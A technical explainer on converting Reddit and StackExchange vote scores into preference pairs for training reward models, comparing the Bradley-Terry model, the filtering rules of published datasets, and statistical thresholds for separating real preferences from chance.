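# Converting Vote Counts into Pairwise Preference Labels

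## Vote scores, preference labels and the Bradley-Terry model

Reddit and StackExchange are websites where people post questions, other people write answers, and readers vote the answers up or down. Each site shows a score beside every answer, which is its net vote count. Since at least 2021, researchers who train language models have treated these scores as a record of what people prefer. They take two answers to the same question and label the higher-scoring one "preferred". The question, its two answers and the label form a preference pair, and researchers collect hundreds of thousands or millions of these pairs. The conversion takes a few lines of code, but the meaning of the label is harder to settle because voters react to one answer at a time, while a preference is a comparison between two.

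### What a reward model learns from

Developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single number meant to predict which answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes where the reward model fits in the training of a language model. Developers first train the language model to imitate good answers that people wrote. They then show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the reward model to their choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high numbers from the reward model. Developers use comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. If the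 labels make the reward model inaccurate, the language model can learn to exploit its errors.

Good comparisons cost money, and *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual size of a carefully made preference dataset at thousands to tens of thousands of pairs. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, used public archives to prepare 5.8 million training pairs from StackExchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. When they paid contractors to compare Anthropic's models, they collected about 6,000 comparisons, and the contractors barely distinguished a model with 13 billion parameters from one with 52 billion. The researchers attributed this to limited instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. Voters on a specialist forum, such as one about cooking, at least take part because they care about the subject.

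In those 2021 experiments, the models trained first on public pairs, drawn from votes and from reverted vandalism on Wikipedia, and then on a small set of more specific comparisons. This warm-up reduced the number of specific comparisons they needed to reach a given accuracy. But when Askell and colleagues used the preference loss alone in the warm-up, it helped only while the later dataset was small. With larger datasets, the models did worse than with no warm-up. Adding ordinary next-word training on the better answer fixed this. They guessed that models pick up shallow features such as length from preference training alone. By 2023 Stanford was offering 385,000 Reddit pairs as direct training data for reward models, which requires better labels than a warm-up does.

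### How each site computes its score

On Reddit, a comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes, according to the documentation Stanford published with its pairs. On StackExchange, the score is upvotes minus downvotes, which the network's help page *established user* describes as the sum of the up and down votes. A comment with 14 upvotes and 3 downvotes therefore shows 12 on Reddit and 11 on StackExchange. The extra point matters mainly when scores are small. If one answer has two upvotes and the other has one, the score ratio (the higher score divided by the lower) is 2 on StackExchange and 1.5 on Reddit.

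The sites also differ in who can vote. Any logged-in Reddit user may vote once on a post (*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, 2016). StackExchange has traditionally required users to earn the right to vote. On Stack Overflow, its programming site, users needed 15 points of reputation to upvote and 125 to downvote, until Stack Overflow (2025) announced "free votes" for users below those limits. According to Stack Overflow's help page, these users get five free votes a week, and a voter loses a point of reputation for downvoting an answer. Stack Overflow scores from 2020 and 2026 therefore come from differently selected voters, though on both dates the rules discouraged downvotes more than upvotes.

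Reddit also adds noise to the vote numbers it displays. It has long "fuzzed" them so that vote manipulators can't see whether their efforts work. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) reports that before June 2014 the fuzzing changed the displayed upvotes and downvotes but kept the difference between them accurate. Reddit later overhauled its scores, and the news report *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016) quotes the company as keeping "some slight fuzzing". A one-point difference between two Reddit scores may therefore be due to fuzzing alone.

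### What a score leaves out

The biggest omission from a vote score is the number of readers. Stoddard points out that an answer with five upvotes may have had five readers or five hundred, and that these two cases lead to opposite conclusions about its quality. Even the site's page-view figures would not fully solve this problem, since many visitors never scroll to the bottom of the page. Miller faces the same problem in *Ranking News Items With Upvotes*, because inferring the chance that a random user upvotes an item requires knowing or assuming how many users saw it.

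A StackExchange score is upvotes minus downvotes, so it doesn't show how many of each an answer received. An answer with ten upvotes and eight downvotes scores 2, and so does an answer with two upvotes and no downvotes, even though voters disagreed about the first and few voted on the second. StackExchange shows the separate counts only to users with at least 1,000 reputation points. The Reddit pairs that Stanford released include the share of upvotes for the post that asked the question, but only the net score for each comment.

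A score also does not identify the voters. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and the audience can change during voting. In Stoddard's example, an item ranked low in Reddit's news section is seen only by visitors to that section. If it climbs to the top, it may reach the site's front page, where a different group of users votes on it.

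A dataset builder can't tell from two vote scores whether anyone read both answers. Twenty people may have upvoted one answer and left before the other appeared. In a paid comparison, by contrast, the annotator has both answers on the screen.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Nearly all reward models trained on pairs rest on a formula that Ernst Zermelo published in 1928 for rating chess players and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. Each item has a quality number r, and item A beats item B with probability

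P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(rA - rB))).

The logistic curve, or sigmoid, turns the quality gap rA - rB into the probability that A wins. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% for large positive gaps and 0% for large negative ones. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, write the same model with positive strengths, so that A wins with probability πA / (πA + πB). The two forms are equivalent when r is the logarithm of π.

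To fit the model, a developer adjusts the reward model's numbers so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one pair this means making the following loss small:

loss = -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model gives A the number 1.2 and B the number 0.4. The quality gap is 0.8, and the predicted chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + exp(-0.8)), or about 0.69. The loss is -log(0.69) = 0.37 if the label favours A and -log(0.31) = 1.17 if it favours B. If the model gives both answers the same number, the loss is log 2 = 0.69 for either label.

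When the gap is 0.8, a label for A pulls it up with strength 0.31, the probability the model gave to B, and a label for B pulls it down with strength 0.69. If people choose A in 69% of many comparisons, these pulls cancel and the gap stays at 0.8, so the fitted gap is the log-odds of the observed win rate. If every label favours A, the gap can grow without limit because the loss keeps falling, to 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. A hard label records only which answer won, so it is impossible to tell from a single label whether the contest was close.

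Pairs also don't measure absolute quality. As Liu and colleagues note, only differences in reward affect the likelihood, so adding ten to every answer's reward changes no prediction. When both answers in each pair come from the same question, the labels never directly compare a baking answer with a physics answer.

### Five assumptions

Training on preference pairs with this loss, and reading the result as what people prefer, takes five assumptions.

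1. Each answer has one quality number. Accuracy and friendliness do not get separate numbers, and neither do beginners' and experts' opinions.
2. The chance that A beats B depends only on the quality gap, through the logistic curve.
3. Each label is a choice between the two answers. Somebody considered both and picked one, which is a head-to-head preference.
4. The labels are independent of one another. Once the quality numbers are fixed, the result of one comparison carries no information about the result of the next.
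5. Whether a pair enters the data does not depend on who won.

The rule about the quality gap implies that odds multiply along a chain, which one can check. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues, following a 1955 argument by I. J. Good, show that this multiplication rule is enough to produce the Bradley-Terry model. The exact shape of the curve matters less. The main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, and in practice the two models usually fit very similarly.

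The standard statement of the model includes independence. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) assumes that comparisons between different pairs are independent, and that repeated comparisons of the same pair are independent draws with the same winning probability. Statements of the model seldom specify that a label is a choice or that selection does not depend on the winner, presumably because an ordinary paid comparison meets both conditions. The annotator sees two answers and picks one, and the developer keeps the result regardless of which answer won.

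Votes come with no such guarantee, and selection can substantially bias the fitted quality gap. If a builder keeps every comparison that A won but discards half of those that B won, then for the pair with a true gap of 0.8, A's share of wins rises from 69% to about 82%. The fitted gap becomes 1.49, and more data selected the same way will not correct it.

### From votes to Bradley-Terry: a count model

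A simple model of voting connects vote counts to the Bradley-Terry formula. In this model, each answer has an exposure, the number of readers who saw it and could have voted on it, and an approval rate, the share of those readers who upvote it. An answer with an exposure of 1,000 and an approval rate of 3% should collect about 30 upvotes.

The actual number will vary around 30. When many readers each have a small, independent chance of upvoting, the total closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of scattered events, whose only parameter is its mean. So let the upvotes on A and B be independent Poisson counts with means

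mA = (exposure of A) × (approval rate of A)

mB = (exposure of B) × (approval rate of B).

Stoddard fitted a model of this form to Reddit and to Hacker News, a similar site for technology links. The expected number of votes in each ten-minute interval was the exponential of the sum of a position term and a quality term, which is the same as a viewing rate multiplied by an approval rate.

Now suppose that exactly one upvote has arrived on the two answers together. The Poisson formula gives the probability of one vote on A and none on B as mA × exp(-mA) × exp(-mB). For one vote on B and none on A it is mB × exp(-mA) × exp(-mB). The exponential factors are the same in both and cancel, so

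P(the vote is on A) = mA / (mA + mB).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with mA and mB as the strengths. Hamilton and colleagues give the same derivation for two teams that score at random, where the first to score wins. For any total of n upvotes on A and B, each upvote goes to A with this probability, independently of the others. If the approval rates stay constant, the result holds even when traffic varies during the day, because a sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count. Only total exposure matters in that case.

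The odds that the vote is on A are mA to mB. Write r for the logarithm of the approval rate and take logarithms:

log-odds that the vote is on A = rA - rB + log(exposure of A / exposure of B).

When both answers get equal exposure, the exposure term is log 1 = 0, and the model is exactly Bradley-Terry, with the log of the approval rate as the quality number. Suppose 1,000 people read each answer and the approval rates are 3% for A and 2% for B. The quality gap is log(0.03 / 0.02) = 0.41. A expects 30 upvotes and B expects 20, so a vote on one of the two goes to A with probability 30 / 50, or 60%. If only 500 people see A, its expected upvotes drop to 15. The exposure term is then log(0.5) = -0.69, the log-odds become -0.29, and the vote goes to A only 43% of the time, even though A still has the higher quality number.

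The exact match holds for single votes. But a label in a vote-derived dataset records which answer has the higher total, and the probability of A having the higher total differs from the probability of a single vote going to A.

The derivation produces the Bradley-Terry formula, but no voter chose between A and B, or even had to see both. For readers who did see both, Hamilton and colleagues describe another derivation, which uses the Rasch model from educational testing, where candidates of differing ability take tests of differing difficulty. Here each answer is a candidate, each reader is a test whose difficulty is the reader's strictness, and an upvote is a pass. Among readers who upvote exactly one of the two answers, strictness cancels out and the Bradley-Terry formula appears again. The quality number is now the log-odds of approval, log(p / (1 - p)) for an approval rate p, instead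 of log p.

The change is trivial for approval rates of 3% and 2%, where the quality gap becomes 0.42 instead of 0.41. For rates of 60% and 40%, the gap rises from 0.41 to 0.81, which moves the win probability from 60% to 69%. The Poisson approximation already requires low approval rates, so the two routes nearly agree where the count model is believable. Both still measure approval, but someone asked to pick between two answers might pick the one that fewer people bother to upvote.

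### What the count model omits

Comparing upvotes alone ignores downvotes, which can change which answer leads. Suppose 4% of readers upvote A and 2% downvote it, while 2.5% upvote B and nobody downvotes it. With 1,000 readers each, A leads by 40 upvotes to 25, but B leads by 25 to 20 on StackExchange's score, which subtracts downvotes from upvotes. Stoddard accounted for downvotes by modelling the total number of votes, then multiplying it by the upvote share minus the downvote share. A dataset builder who has only net scores cannot make that correction.

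The derivation also leaves out herding, the influence of already visible votes on the next voter, which breaks the independence it assumes. Stoddard's full model, which included terms for an item's age and current score, captured between 50% and 80% of the variation in votes, but the votes were over-dispersed, meaning that their variance was larger than their mean, while a Poisson count has equal variance and mean. The data consisted mostly of links to outside articles, and Stoddard deliberately excluded discussion sections, so the fit is only indirect evidence about answers to questions.

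Readers also differ in taste, so the quality gap between two answers depends on who is reading. Suppose half of a thread's readers are experts and half are beginners. Among experts, 4% upvote A, and among beginners nobody does, while B gets 2% from both groups. Each answer has an average approval rate of 2%, so the quality gap is zero, although neither group rates the answers equally. If the thread then reaches a wider audience in which three out of four readers are beginners, A's average falls to 1% and B moves ahead by a gap of 0.69, even though neither answer has changed. Paid annotators also disagree with one another, but the developer can at least record who gave which label.

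## The conversion rules used in published datasets

Anyone building a dataset from vote scores has to decide how big a lead makes one answer "preferred", and whether it matters which answer was posted first. These rules differ noticeably across eight datasets. The oldest, from 2020, was used to train Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT*, a set of models that rank possible replies in a Reddit conversation. Askell and colleagues followed in 2021 with one dataset from StackExchange and one from Reddit. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has 385,000 Reddit pairs, was public by March 2023, when *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) described it. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023) added StackExchange that July.

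Also in 2023, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues built training pairs from a much larger collection of StackExchange posts in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*. *StackExchange Paired*, an undated dataset on Hugging Face, has the simplest conversion rule. The most recent dataset, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), compares short stories that Reddit users wrote in response to the same prompt.

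In the table, X is the answer that the builder labels as preferred and Y is the other one.

| Dataset | Date | Size | What X needs to beat Y | Other filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT (Microsoft Research) | 2020 | 133 million pairs, from upvotes and replies | Same parent, no more than one hour apart, X has more upvotes | In validation and testing only: a lead of at least 20 votes and a rank gap of at least 0.5 |
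| Askell and colleagues, StackExchange | 2021 | 5.8 million training pairs | Higher value of log2(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if accepted | One sampled pair per question |
| Askell and colleagues, Reddit | 2021 | 1.1 million training pairs | More upvotes | Selected subreddits, no deleted comments or bots, one sampled pair per post |
| *StackExchange Paired* | Undated | 10 to 100 million rows | A better rating | At most 10 pairs per question |
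| SHP (Stanford) | 2023 | 385,563 pairs | Higher score, and X came no earlier than Y | Post score at least 10, both comment scores at least 2 |
| SHP-2 (Stanford NLP) | July 2023 | 4.8 million pairs | Same as SHP | Reddit as in SHP; on StackExchange, post score at least 5 and any answer score except 0 |
| Rosset and colleagues | 2023 | 905,000 posts | More upvotes | At least one pair in the post with a 30% lead |
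| LitBench (Fein and colleagues) | 2025 | 43,827 training and 2,480 test pairs | A lead of at least 25% of X's upvotes, and X came later | Both stories have at least 10 upvotes; limits on length |

Rosset and colleagues give their dataset's size in posts, with about 3.4 answers each, while most of the others give theirs in pairs. Stevens describes SHP as containing 385,000 posts, but that is the number of pairs. Stanford collected at most 7,500 posts from each of 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), so at most 135,000 in total. Microsoft's 133 million pairs also include some in which the winner is the comment with more replies or a longer discussion below it, regardless of votes.

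### How large a lead counts

The loosest rule accepts any lead. Askell and colleagues used it for Reddit, where one extra upvote was enough, and Microsoft Research also trained on pairs with any lead. Microsoft's published commands include a 20-vote threshold and a minimum rank gap of 0.5, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, but only for evaluating the model. Applying the 20-vote threshold to a training set is therefore stricter than what Microsoft did. Its upvote model picked the winning reply in 68.3% of 5,000 test pairs, all of which had a clear winner.

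Askell and colleagues scored each StackExchange answer as log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with negative upvotes scored -1, so "upvotes" must mean upvotes minus downvotes. They then sampled two answers with different scores from each question, skipping questions whose answers all had the same score.

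The rounding sorts answers into bins that roughly double in width. Counts from 2 to 4 get a score of 2, counts from 5 to 10 get a 3, and counts from 90 to 180 get a 7. An answer with 5 upvotes therefore scores higher than one with 4, but an answer with 180 upvotes scores the same as one with 90.

The accepted mark, which the asker alone decides, is worth a full step, about as much as doubling the votes. An accepted answer with 50 upvotes therefore ties with an unaccepted one with 100. The asker's decision is arguably closer to a head-to-head preference than any vote is, since the asker picks one answer from those on the page, though often before the later answers have arrived.

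For most of their experiments, Askell and colleagues then replaced each ranked pair, say A over B, with two new comparisons. In one, A with the label "good" beats the same text with the label "bad". In the other, B with the label "bad" beats B with the label "good". Because A and B are never compared with each other, the model learns to sort answers into good and bad, and the loss no longer directly reflects the quality gap between two answers to the same question. On average, this version did about 5 percentage points better than the ranked pairs when the later, more specific dataset had 500 pairs, and 2 points better when it had 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking when the next task ranks things differently. Most of the paper's results come from the good-or-bad version, which matters to anyone who wants to train a reward model directly on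 the 5.8 million ranked pairs.

*StackExchange Paired* pairs two answers whenever one "was rated better" than the other, and samples at most 10 pairs per question. Five answers with different ratings make 10 pairs, so the limit can only affect questions with six or more answers. The description doesn't specify whether the rating is the raw vote count or something like the rounded logarithm. An answer with 150 upvotes ranks above one with 120 on raw votes, but ties with it after rounding.

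Rosset and colleagues and Fein and colleagues both require a minimum percentage lead, but they calculate the percentage from different counts. Rosset and colleagues divide the lead by the lower count, so a 30% lead means a score ratio of at least 1.3. Fein and colleagues divide it by the winner's count, so a 25% lead means a ratio of at least 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, which is slightly stricter. With 130 upvotes against 100, the lead is 30% of the loser's count but only 23% of the winner's, so the pair passes the first rule and fails the second. The published numbers confirm that LitBench uses the winner's count. Its losing stories have at least 10 upvotes and its winning stories at least 14, the first whole number above 10 / 0.75 = 13.3. If the 25% referred to the loser's count, a winner with 13 would have been enough.

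The 30% rule filters posts. Rosset and colleagues kept a post if it had at least two answers, at least one answer with positive upvotes, and at least one pair in which the higher-voted answer had 30% more upvotes than the lower-voted one. For the pairs themselves, they describe only a requirement that the preferred answer have more upvotes, so a post kept because of one clear pair can also contribute pairs with nearly equal upvotes.

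They made up for this by treating close and clear pairs differently in training. For a pair with v1 upvotes against v2, they set a margin of log10(v1 / v2), which requires both counts to be positive, and used the loss

loss = max(0, margin - (r_chosen - r_rejected)).

A 30% lead in votes gives a margin of 0.11, and a tenfold lead gives a margin of 1. The loss is zero once the gap between the model's quality scores reaches the margin, so training doesn't push two nearly equal answers far apart. The Bradley-Terry loss with hard labels, however, keeps widening the gap for every pair. With the margin loss, a gap of 0.11 is a target set from the votes, and the logistic curve no longer converts it into a probability of winning as it does under Bradley-Terry.

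### Which answer came first

Microsoft Research discards a pair if the two replies appeared more than an hour apart. Either the earlier or the later reply can win.

Stanford's time filter keeps a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. The reasoning is that the later comment won despite having less exposure. Stevens describes the same reasoning, and Fein and colleagues adopted it for LitBench, crediting the Stanford group.

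Stanford's documentation contradicts itself on the direction of this filter. The introduction gives the rule as above, but the list of selection criteria further down admits a preference for A over B only if A "was written no later than B", which is the reverse. Anyone who implemented the list as written would keep the pairs that the introduction rules out, in which the winner had more time to collect votes. The SHP-2 documentation repeats the quoted phrase.

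Each SHP record has a seconds_difference field, which Stanford defines as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other one, and which is never negative. A record in Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* shows the same direction. It compares two answers to a question on StackExchange's site for academics about what to reply when an author asks, "did you review my paper?" One answer has a score of 2. The other, posted 23,048 seconds (almost six and a half hours) later, has a score of 5. The record labels the later answer as preferred and gives a score ratio of 2.5. A "no later than" rule would have excluded this record. The phrase is presumably a slip for "no earlier than", which would agree with the introduction and with the field's minimum of zero.

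A Reddit record in an unofficial copy of the *SHP-2* documentation supports the same conclusion. A comment with a score of 340 is preferred over one with a score of 166 that was posted two seconds earlier. The filter has no minimum delay, so a two-second gap is treated the same as a six-hour one. The filters also don't take a comment's subject into account. The question was how to separate raspberries into their individual seeds, but the losing comment is about raspberry stains fading from a dress.

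### Which posts and answers qualify

The builders also restricted which posts and answers could enter a pair. For SHP, the Stanford team chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts usually ask something and readers value replies for being helpful. Posts beyond a subreddit's top 1,000 are hard to retrieve, so the team started with the top 1,000 and used Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each. SHP is therefore skewed towards popular questions and ones similar to them.

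For SHP, Stanford kept only unedited text posts from before 2023 that Reddit did not mark as adult content. It dropped comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who wrote the post. Each post needed a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2, which on Reddit means at least one more upvote than downvotes. A comment that readers disliked on balance therefore cannot appear in SHP, even as the losing answer. Stanford took at most 50 comments per post, which allows up to 1,225 pairs per thread before the other filters.

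SHP-2 covers 129 communities, 70 from Reddit and 59 from StackExchange. The Reddit filters stayed the same, but the StackExchange filters are looser because Stanford judged that StackExchange's stricter moderation would give the same quality with lower thresholds. A question needs a score of only 5 and can have any number of answers. Edited questions are allowed if the edit came before the answers. Answers can also have negative scores. Stanford reasoned that a negative score on StackExchange probably means an answer is inaccurate rather than toxic, which makes it a useful example of a worse answer.

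Negative scores can push the score ratio below 1, although Stanford describes it as always at least 1. If an answer with a score of 5 beats one with -2, the ratio is -2.5. If -1 beats -4, it is 0.25. Keeping only SHP-2 pairs with a ratio of 2 or more would discard both pairs, even though readers in the first approved of one answer and rejected the other. For the StackExchange part, it is safer to base the threshold directly on the two scores.

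Askell and colleagues chose about 50 subreddits that they believed had the best data. Some are also on Stanford's list, such as the one for simple explanations, but others are for idle thoughts and mildly interesting pictures. In those forums, the higher-scored comment is probably more often the funnier one than the more helpful one. They also paired comments at any depth in a discussion. Each item in a pair is a chain of comments, and the two chains differ only in the last comment. According to Stanford, this Reddit data never became public.

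Microsoft's DialogRPT data has also become hard to rebuild, because its extraction program stopped working after the public Reddit archive it used disappeared from its host server.

LitBench has the narrowest source, a single creative writing subreddit with 18.9 million subscribers. Fein and colleagues dropped stories shorter than 50 words or longer than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and balanced the pairs so that longer stories did not win more often. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from after 2 January 2023. Applying only the 10-upvote minimum and the lead threshold to the training stories gave 395,000 pairs. The full procedure left 43,827, about one in nine.

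### One thread under every rule

An invented thread makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a question gets four answers:

| Answer | Time after the question | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 minutes | 120 |
| B | 20 minutes | 150 |
| C | 3 hours | 95 |
| D | 1 day | 12 |

Nobody downvotes anything, the asker accepts no answer, and the question and all four answers pass every filter on content, length and minimum score. Each score is the number of upvotes, and adding Reddit's extra point would not change any of the results.

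| Rule | Pairs it allows | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Any lead in raw votes | B over A, B over C, B over D, A over C, A over D, C over D | 6 |
| 30% lead, applied to each pair | B over C, B over D, A over D, C over D | 4 |
| Rounded logarithm | A over D, B over D, C over D | 3 |
| At most one hour apart (DialogRPT training) | B over A | 1 |
| Winner came later (SHP and SHP-2) | B over A | 1 |
| Winner came later, with a lead of 25% of its upvotes (LitBench) | None | 0 |

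For four answers with different vote counts, the all-pairs rule produces all six possible pairs. *StackExchange Paired* would do the same if its ratings are raw votes. The Reddit recipe of Askell and colleagues would sample only one of the six per post.

The 30% rule removes two of the six pairs, because B has only 1.25 times as many upvotes as A, and A has only 1.26 times as many as C, both below the required 1.3. The other four pairs pass because B has 1.58 times as many upvotes as C, and all three of the early answers have at least 7.9 times as many as D. If the rule filters posts, as Rosset and colleagues literally describe it, one of these four pairs is enough to admit the thread, and all six pairs are kept. The B over A pair would then have a training margin of only 0.10, compared with 1.10 for B over D.

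The logarithm gives 6.92 for A, 7.24 for B and 6.58 for C, which all round to 7, and 3.70 for D, which rounds to 4. Only the three pairs that include D have different scores, and the recipe would sample one of them. If the asker accepts C, its score rises to 8 and it also beats A and B, even though B has 55 more upvotes than C. Under the other rules, the answer with fewer votes never wins.

The one-hour rule keeps only the pair A and B, which arrived 15 minutes apart. C came 160 minutes after B, and D came most of a day after the others. In validation, Microsoft Research would probably drop the preference for B over A too. B's lead of 30 votes is large enough, but A and B are adjacent in a ranking of four, so their ranks differ by less than 0.5 if ranks run from 0 to 1.

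SHP keeps only the pair B over A, because B received more votes than A despite being posted later. It drops the other five pairs because the answer with more votes was posted first. The mistaken wording in Stanford's selection list would instead keep those five and drop B over A.

LitBench's time filter also leaves only B over A, but the threshold then removes that pair because B's lead of 30 is only 20% of its 150 upvotes, and the minimum is 25%. With ten more upvotes, B would have led by 40, which is exactly 25% of 160, and LitBench would have kept the pair.

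Rules based on posting time and rules that require a wide lead can produce completely different training data from the same thread. SHP keeps only the pair B over A, while the rounded logarithm rule keeps only pairs with D. Those pairs have the widest leads, but they probably also have the largest differences in exposure. If 4,000 people read A and 400 read D, both answers have an approval rate of 3%, and A's tenfold lead comes entirely from exposure.

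DialogRPT's training rule and SHP agree on this thread, but they would differ if A had received the 150 upvotes and B the 120. The one-hour rule would still keep the pair and label it A over B, while SHP would drop it, so the thread would contribute nothing. The Bradley-Terry model requires that whether a pair enters the data not depend on which answer won. The one-hour rule meets this requirement, but SHP's rule does not because, unless both answers appeared in the same second, it keeps a pair only if the later answer won.

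## Setting the score threshold

In the invented thread above, the 30% rule drops the pair B over A because 150 upvotes against 120 is a score ratio of only 1.25. The same rule keeps a pair with 4 upvotes against 3, where the ratio is 1.33. If the answers were equally good, chance would produce a lead of at least 4 to 3 in that direction half the time, and a lead of at least 150 to 120 only about 4% of the time. A builder who sets a score threshold usually wants both answers that differ in quality and labels that don't come from luck, and these two aims need different measurements.

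### Four thresholds in quiet and busy threads

A threshold can apply to the ratio of two scores, their difference, their ranks in the thread, or their log bins, the rounded logarithms that Askell and colleagues used on StackExchange. Traffic affects each of these differently. We can compare them using the earlier example, in which 3% of readers upvote A and 2% upvote B, with equal exposure and no downvotes, if we assume the counts exactly match their expected values.

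| Readers of each answer | Upvotes | Ratio | Difference | Ranks | Log-bin scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 1,000 | 30 and 20 | 1.5 | 10 | 1 and 2 | 5 and 4 |
| 10,000 | 300 and 200 | 1.5 | 100 | 1 and 2 | 8 and 8 |

Extra traffic multiplies both counts by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1.5. In the count model, the logarithm of the ratio estimates the quality gap between the two answers, so a minimum ratio sets a minimum estimated gap. This minimum means the same thing in every thread as long as the two answers had equal exposure.

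The difference in votes grows with traffic. Microsoft Research's validation threshold of 20 votes would drop the same pair of answers at 100 or 1,000 readers and keep it at 10,000. It would also keep a pair with 1,020 and 1,000 upvotes, where the estimated gap is only 0.02. A dataset built this way consists mostly of pairs from busy threads.

Ranks don't change with traffic, but they also don't reflect the size of the lead. Answers with 11, 10, 9 and 8 upvotes get the same ranks as answers with 1,100, 10, 9 and 8. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024), a study of what Reddit communities reward, used percentiles within each subreddit, with cut-offs at the 95th for "high" scores and the 70th for "low" ones. In most subreddits scores barely rose up to the 70th percentile, and in almost all of them the first sharp rise came at the 95th. A rank gap between the 20th and 70th percentiles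 may therefore amount to very few votes. Percentiles across a whole subreddit also depend on traffic, since an ordinary comment in a busy thread can outrank the best comment in a quiet one.

Log bins behave roughly like ratios, but in the table only the pair with 30 and 20 upvotes is split between different bins.

### How much evidence a lead carries

The three pairs in the table have the same ratio but carry very different amounts of evidence. To measure it, suppose that A and B are equally good, get equal exposure and receive no downvotes. Each upvote then goes to A with probability 1/2, like a coin toss. If the two answers have n upvotes in total, the probability that A gets at least a of them is

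P = [C(n, a) + C(n, a+1) + ... + C(n, n)] / 2^n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of n. For 3 upvotes against 2, n is 5 and the sum is 10 + 5 + 1 = 16, out of 32 possible outcomes, so P is 0.50. For 30 against 20 it is about 0.10, and for 300 against 200 about 0.000005.

These probabilities are for a lead in one direction. A builder labels whichever answer is ahead, so two equally good answers are twice as likely to pass. With five upvotes in total, the chance is 100%, because one answer must have at least three, so a ratio threshold of 1.5 removes none of these pairs.

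For larger counts there is a shortcut. The lead that luck typically produces is about the square root of the total number of votes, so a builder can calculate

z = (lead - 1) / √(total votes)

and look up z in a table of the normal distribution. A z of 1.64 corresponds to a probability of 5%. For 30 against 20, z is 9 / √50 = 1.27, and for 300 against 200 it is 99 / √500 = 4.43. At a fixed ratio, z grows roughly with the square root of the number of votes.

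The absolute difference in votes doesn't measure how strong the evidence for a preference is. If each vote were equally likely to go to either option, the probability of a given option leading by at least 20 votes would be about 0.001 with 40 votes (30 to 10), but 0.34 with 2,000 votes (1,010 to 990).

Some published rules allow pairs with little evidence of a preference. SHP-2's example StackExchange record has scores of 5 and 2, a ratio of 2.5. If neither answer had downvotes and the two were equally good, the probability that a given answer would get at least 5 of the 7 votes is 29/128, or 0.23. For LitBench's weakest permitted pair, 14 upvotes against 10, the same calculation gives 0.27. The margin that Rosset and colleagues calculate from the vote ratio has the same limitation, since 3 votes against 2 and 300 against 200 both get a margin of 0.18.

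Even when a vote gap is very unlikely to arise by chance, unequal exposure can still explain it. If 50% more people read A than B and the two answers are equally good, each upvote has a 60% chance of going to A, so the expected split of 500 votes is 300 to 200. Collecting more votes doesn't correct for exposure, and it makes the wrong label look more certain.

The calculation also assumes that votes are independent, but Stoddard found that they vary more than independent votes would. If the variance were four times the binomial value, z for 300 against 200 would fall from 4.43 to 2.21, and the probability would rise to about 0.01. Herding can cause this extra variation, so the binomial figures are best treated as the most optimistic case.

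### Combining a minimum ratio with a minimum count

A builder can set a minimum ratio to require a large enough quality gap and a minimum number of votes to require enough evidence. For each of four ratios, the table gives the smallest pair of counts at exactly that ratio with a one-directional probability below 5%.

| Minimum ratio | Smallest pair | Minimum total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 135 against 108 | 243 |
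| 1.5 | 48 against 32 | 80 |
| 2 | 20 against 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 12 against 4 | 16 |

One workable rule is to keep a pair if its ratio is at least 2 and the two answers have at least 30 upvotes in total. Every pair that passes has a one-directional probability below 5%, so fewer than 10% of equally good pairs pass. For the 30% lead that Rosset and colleagues use, the minimum total would be about 175 upvotes.

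A minimum total drops some low-vote pairs with clear leads, such as 20 upvotes against 2, where z is 3.6. A builder who wants to keep such pairs can replace the minimum total with a minimum z of 1.64. The ratio is still necessary, because z alone would admit 10,500 upvotes against 10,000, where luck is unlikely to explain the lead but the estimated quality gap is only 0.05. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives some direct evidence for requiring wide leads. It reports that, in an earlier experiment with Reddit images, net upvotes reliably indicated people's choices only when score differences were large.

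Either version favours popular questions, since an unpopular question may never collect 30 votes. On a small StackExchange site this could remove whole topics.

Requiring high scores may also help by selecting pairs whose answers are both competent but still distinguishable. *AIR* (2025) gives this explanation for its results on preference pairs with quality ratings instead of votes. With the difference between the two ratings controlled, pairs whose better answer scored 8 or more gave results 9.35 points higher overall than pairs whose better answer scored 6 or less. In the paper's example, a pair rated 9 and 7 is more useful than one rated 3 and 1, but a ratio threshold would be more likely to keep the second pair because its ratio is 3 rather than 1.29. It is unclear how far this applies to votes, because a high vote score reflects traffic as well as quality.

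### Log bins near their boundaries

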